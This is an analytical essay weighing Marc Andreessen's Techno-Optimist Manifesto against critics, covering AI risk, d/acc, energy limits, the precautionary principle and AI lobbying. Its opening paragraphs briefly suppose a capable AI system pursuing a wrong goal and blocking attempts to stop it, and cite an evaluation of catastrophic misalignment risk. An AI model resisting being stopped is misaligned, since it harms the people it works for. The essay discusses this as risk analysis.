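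The toaster comparison fails because a system can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program has no survival instinct, but it steers towards checkmate and blocks its opponent's attempts to stop it. Developers train AI systems to complete tasks, and a capable system with the wrong task could do great harm without hating anyone. Point Nine, a venture capital firm, makes a similar objection in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, although it shares Andreessen's hopes for AI in education and medicine. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when he describes its benefits but treats it as only code when he discusses its dangers.

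Andreessen's demand for testable claims has more force, and researchers have since tried to meet it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR examined the AI company Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This gives Andreessen some support, but limited ability protects people less as models become more capable, which he wants to happen as fast as possible.

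### Buterin's alternative: d/acc

Buterin calls his feelings about techno-optimism "warm, but nuanced". He thinks opponents of technology imagine safety behind humanity and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists imagine danger behind and utopia ahead. He sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He therefore thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that people have to choose it deliberately because maximising profit won't lead to the right one. Smith's point about research applies here too, since a company that makes a city safer from epidemics can't charge everyone who benefits.

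Buterin considers AI different from earlier technologies because it could cause human extinction. He also doubts that people would want a future under superintelligent AI, even if they survived. Like many libertarians, he fears that AI will help governments and companies concentrate power. When he asked people on three social media platforms what to do with a technology too dangerous to release to everyone, large majorities preferred a ten-year delay to giving anyone a monopoly on it. Unchained quotes him as saying that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

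His alternative is d/acc, short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Better ventilation, disease monitoring and vaccines would protect against pandemics. Secure software and cryptography would protect computers and privacy, and tools such as crowd-written fact checks on Twitter would help people judge what they read. Buterin expects such a world to be freer as well as safer, because people who can defend themselves have less need for a powerful protector.

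The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a forerunner of this idea in 2002, which he called "differential technological development." Nielsen discusses it in a set of notes. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He proposed instead to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The order matters for Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem technology creates. A vaccine that arrives after a pandemic can't help the people who have already died, and after human extinction nobody would be left to invent a remedy.

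Defence can't always be separated from attack, however. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. It is also unclear what would defend people against a hostile superintelligence. Bitcoinist reports that in a follow-up essay Buterin went beyond accelerating defence and called for liability rules and regulatory safeguards, warning that superintelligence might be only five years away.

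The statistician Nate Silver was also sympathetic but had doubts. According to the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he counted about 108 statements in the manifesto and agreed with 84% of them, or about 91. He thought the others were exaggerated, and he objected to accelerationism where AI poses an existential risk. Because someone could agree with every line about markets and electric light and still want to slow AI down, a tally that counts every statement equally can't show how much of Andreessen's programme Silver accepts.

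### A thousand times more energy

Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries, multiply the rich countries' use by 1,000, and then do the same for everyone else. Deaths from household smoke are a strong reason to take the first step. He argues that the gap in energy use between rich and poor countries will close either because energy production expands or because it shrinks, "making everyone worse off". But rich countries could also use energy more efficiently while poorer ones catch up.

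A 1,000-fold increase in energy use would overheat the Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. By this reference's own calculation, 8 billion people using about 9 kilowatts each, roughly the American level, would need 72 terawatts, nearly four times what the world uses today. A thousand times that is 72,000 terawatts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so human energy use would add 60% to the heat the planet has to radiate into space. To radiate that much, it would have to become more than 30°C hotter, even without any greenhouse effect from burning fuel. A tenfold increase from 72 terawatts would add only 0.6%, but that might still warm the planet by about 1°C.

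This limit applies to clean energy too. Fission and fusion, the two sources Andreessen recommends, emit no carbon dioxide while running but release heat. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they would have to capture more than half of it. Most of the energy could be used in space, where Andreessen expects people to settle eventually, or he may have meant the number only as a sign of ambition. His case for building many more reactors doesn't depend on the number.

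He supports that case with Project Independence, Richard Nixon's energy programme of 1973. In the manifesto he says that Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but he told Pethokoukis the date was 1980, which would have meant finishing almost three plants a week. Nixon did set 1980 as the date for energy independence, and he asked for faster licensing of nuclear plants, but he did not call for 1,000 of them in his speech announcing the project. The number probably comes from the Atomic Energy Commission, which at the time forecast about 1,000 reactors by 2000.

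A thousand large reactors could have produced nearly twice as much electricity as the United States now uses, so Andreessen is right that they could have supplied a zero-carbon grid. His claim that Americans can build them "anytime we decide we want to" is less convincing, because the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion and opened about seven years late.

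Andreessen also writes that American carbon emissions per person are lower than 100 years ago, "even without nuclear power". The comparison is correct: Americans emitted roughly 16 tonnes of carbon dioxide each from fossil fuels in the early 1920s, when they burned a lot of coal, and between 14 and 15 tonnes in 2023. But the United States does have nuclear power, which supplies nearly a fifth of its electricity. Total emissions, which are what affect the climate, have also more than doubled because the population has tripled.

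### As cheap as pencils

If intelligence and energy become "too cheap to meter", Andreessen expects all physical goods to become as cheap as pencils. He points out that pencils are hard to make, yet nobody minds if a friend borrows one and doesn't return it. Any price drop is like a raise for buyers, provided their incomes hold up.

Intelligence and energy are only part of what people pay for, though. Suppose a house costs $500,000, including $200,000 for the land. If machines could build the house for nothing, the buyer would still have to pay for the land, and its price might rise because other buyers would also have money left over. AI can't make more land in the centre of London. Cheap transport and taller buildings would help, but local governments often forbid building higher.

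Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices, and by that measure the record is mixed. He conceded to Pethokoukis that prices have risen a great deal in housing, health care and education, which he called much larger sectors than those where technology has lowered prices. He said the price of a wall-sized television is heading toward $100 and that of a four-year degree toward $1 million. He blames the growth of administration and restrictions on innovation. The economist William Baumol offered another explanation. When rising productivity pushes up wages in manufacturing, schools and hospitals have to pay more to keep their staff, even if each teacher or nurse does no more work than before. On his account, the progress that makes televisions cheaper is part of the reason degrees cost more. AI could bring these prices down if it did much of the teaching and nursing, but fewer teachers and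 nurses would then be needed.

Andreessen expects abundance to produce "a lot more people", and thinks the world's population could "quite easily" reach 50 billion. If 50 billion people each used 1,000 times as much energy as people in rich countries use today, they would release almost four times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. He also gives no reason why richer people would have more children. Birth rates have mostly fallen as countries became richer, and Andreessen's own argument about growth relies on this. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s.

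## The list of enemies

If technology can make nearly everything cheap, Andreessen has to explain why houses and degrees keep getting dearer. In the part of the manifesto headed "The Enemy", Andreessen blames a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades "against technology and against life". He gives twelve names for it, which ask for quite different things:

| What it asks for | Name | Meaning |
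|---|---|---|
| Less growth | De-growth | Deliberately shrinking production and consumption in rich countries |
| | The limits of growth | The idea that a finite planet can't support endless growth |
| Growth with conditions | Sustainability | Meeting today's needs without leaving later generations unable to meet theirs |
| | Sustainable Development Goals | 17 goals that the members of the United Nations adopted in 2015 |
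| | ESG | Judging investments by companies' environmental, social and governance records as well as their accounts |
| | Social responsibility | The view that companies owe society more than profits and obedience to the law |
| | Stakeholder capitalism | Running companies for workers, customers and neighbours as well as shareholders |
| Protection from specific harms | Existential risk | A risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects |
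| | Precautionary Principle | A family of rules for acting under uncertainty about serious harm |
| | Trust and safety | Online companies' work against fraud, abuse and illegal content |
| | Tech ethics | The study of what technologists ought and ought not to build |
| | Risk management | Working out what might go wrong and preparing for it |

Of the enemies on the list, only "de-growth" and "the limits of growth" are opposed to growth itself. In 1987, the UN commission that gave sustainability its usual definition called for "a new era of economic growth". The Sustainable Development Goals include growth of at least 7% a year in the poorest countries and modern energy for everyone by 2030. Access to modern energy would prevent many of the deaths from household smoke that trouble Andreessen.

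Conditions on growth can still hinder it, and Andreessen's best argument is that they add up. He told Pethokoukis how much he admired a column by Ezra Klein, a liberal journalist, about the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Klein complained that his own side had attached too many other aims to the law. A company might manage a single rule about unions, diversity or birds' nests, but give up when it faces all of them. Andreessen went further and said it was "impossible to do chip plants in the US". About a year later, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began mass production at its first factory in Arizona. The conditions did not stop it, though they may have added to the cost.

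### From stagnation to the Last Man

Andreessen then lists more opponents in a dozen sentences that begin "Our enemy is". The list includes stagnation, hostility to merit and ambition, statism, central planning and socialism. It also includes bureaucracy, rule by the old and "vetocracy", Francis Fukuyama's word for a system in which too many people can block a decision. Other enemies are corruption, regulatory capture, monopolies, censorship, and decayed institutions that obstruct progress to protect their funding. Andreessen also rejects some visions of a perfected society, including Thomas More's *Utopia* and the state in which the philosopher Alexandre Kojève thought history would end, where all citizens recognise one another as equals.

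Andreessen lists "the ivory tower" as an enemy and accuses its unelected experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives, with total insulation from the consequences". Fortune (2023) wrote that this would amuse anyone who has watched Silicon Valley. Founders and investors also make decisions for people who never elected them, although investors at least lose money when they back a failure.

The last enemy is the Last Man, a figure from Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, which Andreessen quotes at length. The Last Men want comfort and safety, and say they have discovered happiness. They don't know what a star is, and they work as a pastime, taking care that the work doesn't hurt them.

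Andreessen lists Nietzsche's Last Man as an enemy, which is odd for someone who promises abundance. The Last Man lives in a world that has solved its material problems, and he has become small because nothing there is difficult. If all goods become as cheap as pencils, more people might live like him. Andreessen would presumably reply that abundance frees people for exploration and adventure. That may be true for some, but he gives no reason to expect that most people would choose adventure over comfort.

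### "Not bad people"

Andreessen introduces both lists by saying that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He later writes that people hold these ideas because they are "captured" and suffer from *ressentiment*, "a witches' brew of resentment, bitterness, and rage". Techno-optimists, he says, must help them out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". *Ressentiment* is Nietzsche's term for the grudge of people too weak to strike back at the strong, who take revenge by calling strength evil and their own weakness good.

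The two statements are consistent, since a sick person need not be a bad one. But the diagnosis lets Andreessen avoid answering his opponents' arguments. If a woman opposes a reactor because she has calculated that it will cost too much, he needs better figures to answer her, but attributing her opposition to hidden rage lets him ignore the calculation. He gives no evidence that his opponents feel this rage, and it's hard to see what would count against the theory. A few months earlier, he had made the same objection to claims about AI risk, that nothing could falsify them.

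Andreessen doesn't always keep to his assurance that his enemies are not bad people. He attributes to "our elites" a "nihilistic wish" for "more suffering and death", which would make them bad people. He also proclaims "an absolute rejection of resentment", yet he accepts revenge, along with wealth and fame, as a motive up to a point.

### "Many derived from Communism"

Andreessen calls the ideas behind the campaign "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism", but doesn't say which ones. He told Pethokoukis that the mentality goes back to communism and to Fabianism, the British movement for gradual socialism.

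The manifesto's claim that many of the ideas it opposes derive from communism fits de-growth best. André Gorz, a French writer heavily influenced by Marx, was using the French term, *décroissance*, by 1972, and some of de-growth's supporters today call themselves communists. But de-growth owes at least as much to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who had fled communist Romania.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came from business and engineering. The researchers built a computer model in which population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another. When they let existing trends continue in the model, growth ended in collapse within about a century. The Club of Rome, co-founded by Aurelio Peccei, an executive at Fiat and Olivetti, commissioned the report, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the research.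 Andreessen borrows something from this tradition in his own argument about growth when he says that the use of natural resources has "sharp limits".

The term ESG spread through *Who Cares Wins*, a 2004 report by the UN and a group of banks and investors that included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The report argued that companies that handled environmental and social problems well would be worth more to shareholders. "Trust and safety" comes from online commerce. By the early 2000s, eBay was using the phrase for its efforts to stop buyers and sellers from cheating each other. Without those efforts, few people would have sent money to strangers. Andreessen sat on eBay's board from 2008 to 2014.

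Andreessen might mean that the ideas resemble communism in their effects. Milton Friedman, whom the manifesto lists as a patron saint, argued in 1970 that executives who talked of social responsibility were preaching "pure and unadulterated socialism", because they were spending shareholders' money on public purposes, much as a government spends taxes. That argument doesn't depend on where the idea came from, but it applies to only some of the twelve names and has nothing to do with stopping fraud or extinction.

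Communist governments were also enthusiastic about growth, and Soviet planners set ever higher targets for steel and electricity. Andreessen himself told Pethokoukis that early communists expected technological progress to "finally make communism work".

### The precautionary principle

Andreessen discusses the precautionary principle more fully than any other enemy on the list. He calls it "deeply immoral" and writes that it "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power".

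Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, traces the precautionary principle to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the "principle of foresight", in West German clean air laws of the 1960s and 1970s, and dates its first appearance in English to 1982. Jordan and O'Riordan, in *The Precautionary Principle in Contemporary Environmental Policy and Politics*, also place its origins in West German environmental policy. Slides from Japan's Ministry of the Environment date the German law to 1974 and also trace the principle to Swedish policy on chemicals from 1969 and 1973.

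Both countries were building reactors at the time. Sweden opened twelve between 1972 and 1985, and West Germany was still opening new ones in the late 1980s. West Germany's nuclear law of 1959 did use the word *Vorsorge*, in requiring operators to take the precautions that science and technology called for, but the law's purpose was to promote nuclear power. In the United States, utilities placed their last reactor order of the century in 1978, four years before the precautionary principle had an English name.

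Andreessen made a more defensible claim to Pethokoukis, that officials follow the precautionary principle "even if they haven't heard of that term". His example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he said approved no new plant for 40 years. The gap was about 34 years, from 1978 to 2012, and for most of it no utility applied to build one. High interest rates, cost overruns and weak demand for electricity had deterred utilities, though safety rules that changed during construction contributed to the overruns.

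Whether the principle is harmful depends on which version a government follows. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that it means new technologies "should not be allowed to exist unless they're proven to be harmless". This is the strong form, and his objection to it is short:

1. Under the strong form, nobody may use a technology until someone has proved it harmless.
2. Nobody can prove that any technology is harmless, because "you can always make the harm argument".
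3. So nobody may use any new technology.

The objection succeeds. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out another defect in the strong form of the precautionary principle, which is that, applied consistently, it would also forbid precautions. A government that closes a nuclear reactor may keep a coal plant running longer, as Germany roughly did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and coal smoke does not meet the principle's requirement of proven harmlessness.

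The weak form of the precautionary principle is only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The German Environment Agency notes that countries at the 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro committed themselves to the principle. They declared that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. The agency also notes that in 2000 the European Commission called the principle essential to EU risk policy. The Commission wanted measures to be proportionate, and regulators to weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.

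Andreessen writes that the precautionary principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". Under the strong form, the first people to light a fire would have had to prove that it would never burn anyone. Under the weak form, they could have lit it, but uncertainty about whether sparks would reach the dry grass would not have justified leaving the grass uncleared. Andreessen's objection doesn't apply to the weak form, which can even support his position. Under it, uncertainty about climate change is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, including building reactors if they are cost-effective.

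Andreessen could answer that the weak form of the precautionary principle tends to turn into the strong one. An official who approves a dangerous product may lose her job, while hardly anyone notices if she delays a useful one. This problem calls for deadlines and for counting the harm caused by delay, but it doesn't justify rejecting the weak form, which would mean waiting for certainty before preventing serious harm.

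### What the quotation marks might mean

Andreessen puts all twelve names in quotation marks. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) interprets the quotation marks as a signal that the concepts are fine but companies and governments have taken them too far. Smith similarly suggests that Andreessen may be using "sustainability" to mean people who hide de-growth behind a more attractive word.

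This reading makes the list much more reasonable, and some of Andreessen's other comments support it. He told Pethokoukis that the right attitude to a new technology is "we're going to harness the good and we're going to deal with the bad", which fairly describes risk management. But this reading doesn't fit the whole text. Later in the same part, he drops the quotation marks around the precautionary principle and wants to discard it "with extreme prejudice". Axios adds that the line between reasonable and obstructive caution "is in the eye of the beholder", so people who judge badly could use the list to justify their decisions. The manifesto appeared during the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had lost billions of dollars of its customers' money. As Axios acknowledges, a16z had not invested in FTX.

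Axios also accuses Andreessen of inconsistency, because a16z has a written code of ethics and he sat on the board of Meta, which employs many trust and safety staff. The code is weak evidence, since American law requires registered investment advisers to have one, but Meta is a better example. Trust and safety staff remove child abuse images and fraudulent advertisements as well as disputed political posts. Someone who objects only to political censorship should say so instead of listing the whole profession.

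Smith agrees that de-growth belongs on the list of enemies but would remove several others. Government money helped to produce the internet, the sequencing of the human genome and the Covid vaccines. It also paid for the supercomputing centre where Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic. Smith defends bureaucracy with the example of NEPA, an American environmental law that lets citizens delay a project in court for years even if it meets every environmental standard. He would replace the lawsuits with competent officials who could check a project quickly and approve it.

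On sustainability, Smith imagines a small band of people who live off a grove of fruit trees. They learn to cook and eat the seeds, and for a while everyone has more food. Then no new trees grow, and they go hungry. They could stop eating seeds, which would be de-growth, or they could learn to plant some and keep both the food and the trees. Smith concludes that the enemy is short-termism. Solar power, which the manifesto never mentions, is a real case of the same kind. The economist John Quiggin (2023) calls it the best single example in favour of techno-optimism, with annual additions of around 400 gigawatts, almost as much as the world's total nuclear capacity. It grew out of "generous initial support from government", much of it given in the name of sustainability.

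The physicist Mark Buchanan argues more generally for caution. In a 2024 column in Nature Physics, he called the manifesto's vision "wildly oversimplified" and pointed to work on safer plastics and recycling as the kind of progress Andreessen attacks. He explains his reasoning in The Guardian's *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (2025), drawing on the anthropologist Sander van der Leeuw. People solve a problem by building a simplified model of part of the world and acting on it, and whatever the model leaves out leads to side effects. Better fishing gear fed more people but wiped out fish stocks, and the chemicals in non-stick pans have spread almost everywhere.

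More technology can often undo such damage, but removing a chemical from the world's water costs far more than testing it first. Buchanan's argument doesn't show how much testing is enough, though, and inventors can't foresee most side effects no matter how long they wait.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is probably the most persuasive entry on Andreessen's list of enemies. He compares it to "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that AI companies were using people who fear AI as a front. He expected safety rules to create "a permanent cartel" of the two to four companies that could afford to comply, as he thinks the Dodd-Frank Act did in banking after the financial crisis.

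Safety rules can favor large companies over small ones. If safety testing costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, and a startup with $5 million can't afford the tests. This is a good reason to exempt small developers or to make the rules depend on a model's power, but it doesn't show that the tests are useless.

Andreessen also claimed that wherever a few companies have locked up a market, "one hundred percent of the time there's a regulatory barrier". Microsoft, which took the browser market from his company Netscape, is a counterexample. Its hold on personal computers came from how widely its software was used, and the government challenged it in court.

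### From the list to elections

Andreessen still had influence with Democrats when he published the manifesto. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the party's leader in the Senate, listened to him. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024), Andreessen and Horowitz built a political programme around opposing regulatory capture. They call startups "Little Tech" and accuse large companies of building "a wall of laws and regulations" against them. They promise to support politicians who favour startups and oppose those who don't, "regardless of their positions on other issues".

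The essay presents some of the manifesto's enemies more favourably. It credits American success partly to universities, government laboratories and public spending on research, and it calls for a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies abroad. It also judges politicians on a single issue, so a politician could pass its test while favouring the authoritarianism, corruption or speech control that Andreessen had named as enemies nine months before.

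Less than two weeks later, the two men said on their podcast that they would back Donald Trump. Besides the treatment of cryptocurrency and AI, they objected to President Biden's proposed tax on unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner hasn't sold. They had written that it would "absolutely kill" startups and venture capital. The tax would have applied only to people worth more than $100 million, and those with mostly unlisted shares could have postponed paying much of it. Horowitz later said he would also donate in support of Kamala Harris, a friend.

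A critic at Tech Policy Press reads the agenda as a defence of a16z's investments against the Federal Trade Commission, which had pursued companies for false claims about AI. The firm stands to gain from lighter rules, so Andreessen's test for bootleggers applies to him too. But the agenda doesn't defend fraud, and a16z has since accepted some regulation. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), written by the firm's policy chiefs, proposes that governments regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. Under this approach, prosecutors could charge someone who used AI to commit fraud, but no one could require a developer to test a model before releasing it. This works better for harms that a court can remedy afterwards than for catastrophes.

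Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025. States kept passing their own AI laws, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on them. In August, a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, backed a new $100 million network called Leading the Future. According to Fortune (2025), it would support candidates of both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Its main part is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Brockman's involvement complicates the bootlegger argument, because the president of one of the largest AI companies was now funding a campaign for lighter regulation alongside Andreessen. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

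Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the super PAC $12.5 million in 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported. In the first quarter of 2026 it raised another $25 million, all of it from the two men and their firm, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Together they gave about $50 million, more than a third of the roughly $140 million the whole network had raised by April.

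The super PAC's spending had not produced a clear victory by the summer. By late June, it had backed candidates in nearly 30 races. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" after that week's primaries. In July, the super PAC still had $31 million to spend, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

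Public opinion may be a bigger difficulty for Andreessen. He blamed hostility to technology on an elite, but in November 2023 the polling firm Ipsos found that more than 70% of Americans, Democrats and Republicans alike, favoured standards to test AI and ensure its safety. The wish for AI rules therefore isn't confined to an elite, though he may still be right that most Americans are optimists, since people can like technology and still want it tested.
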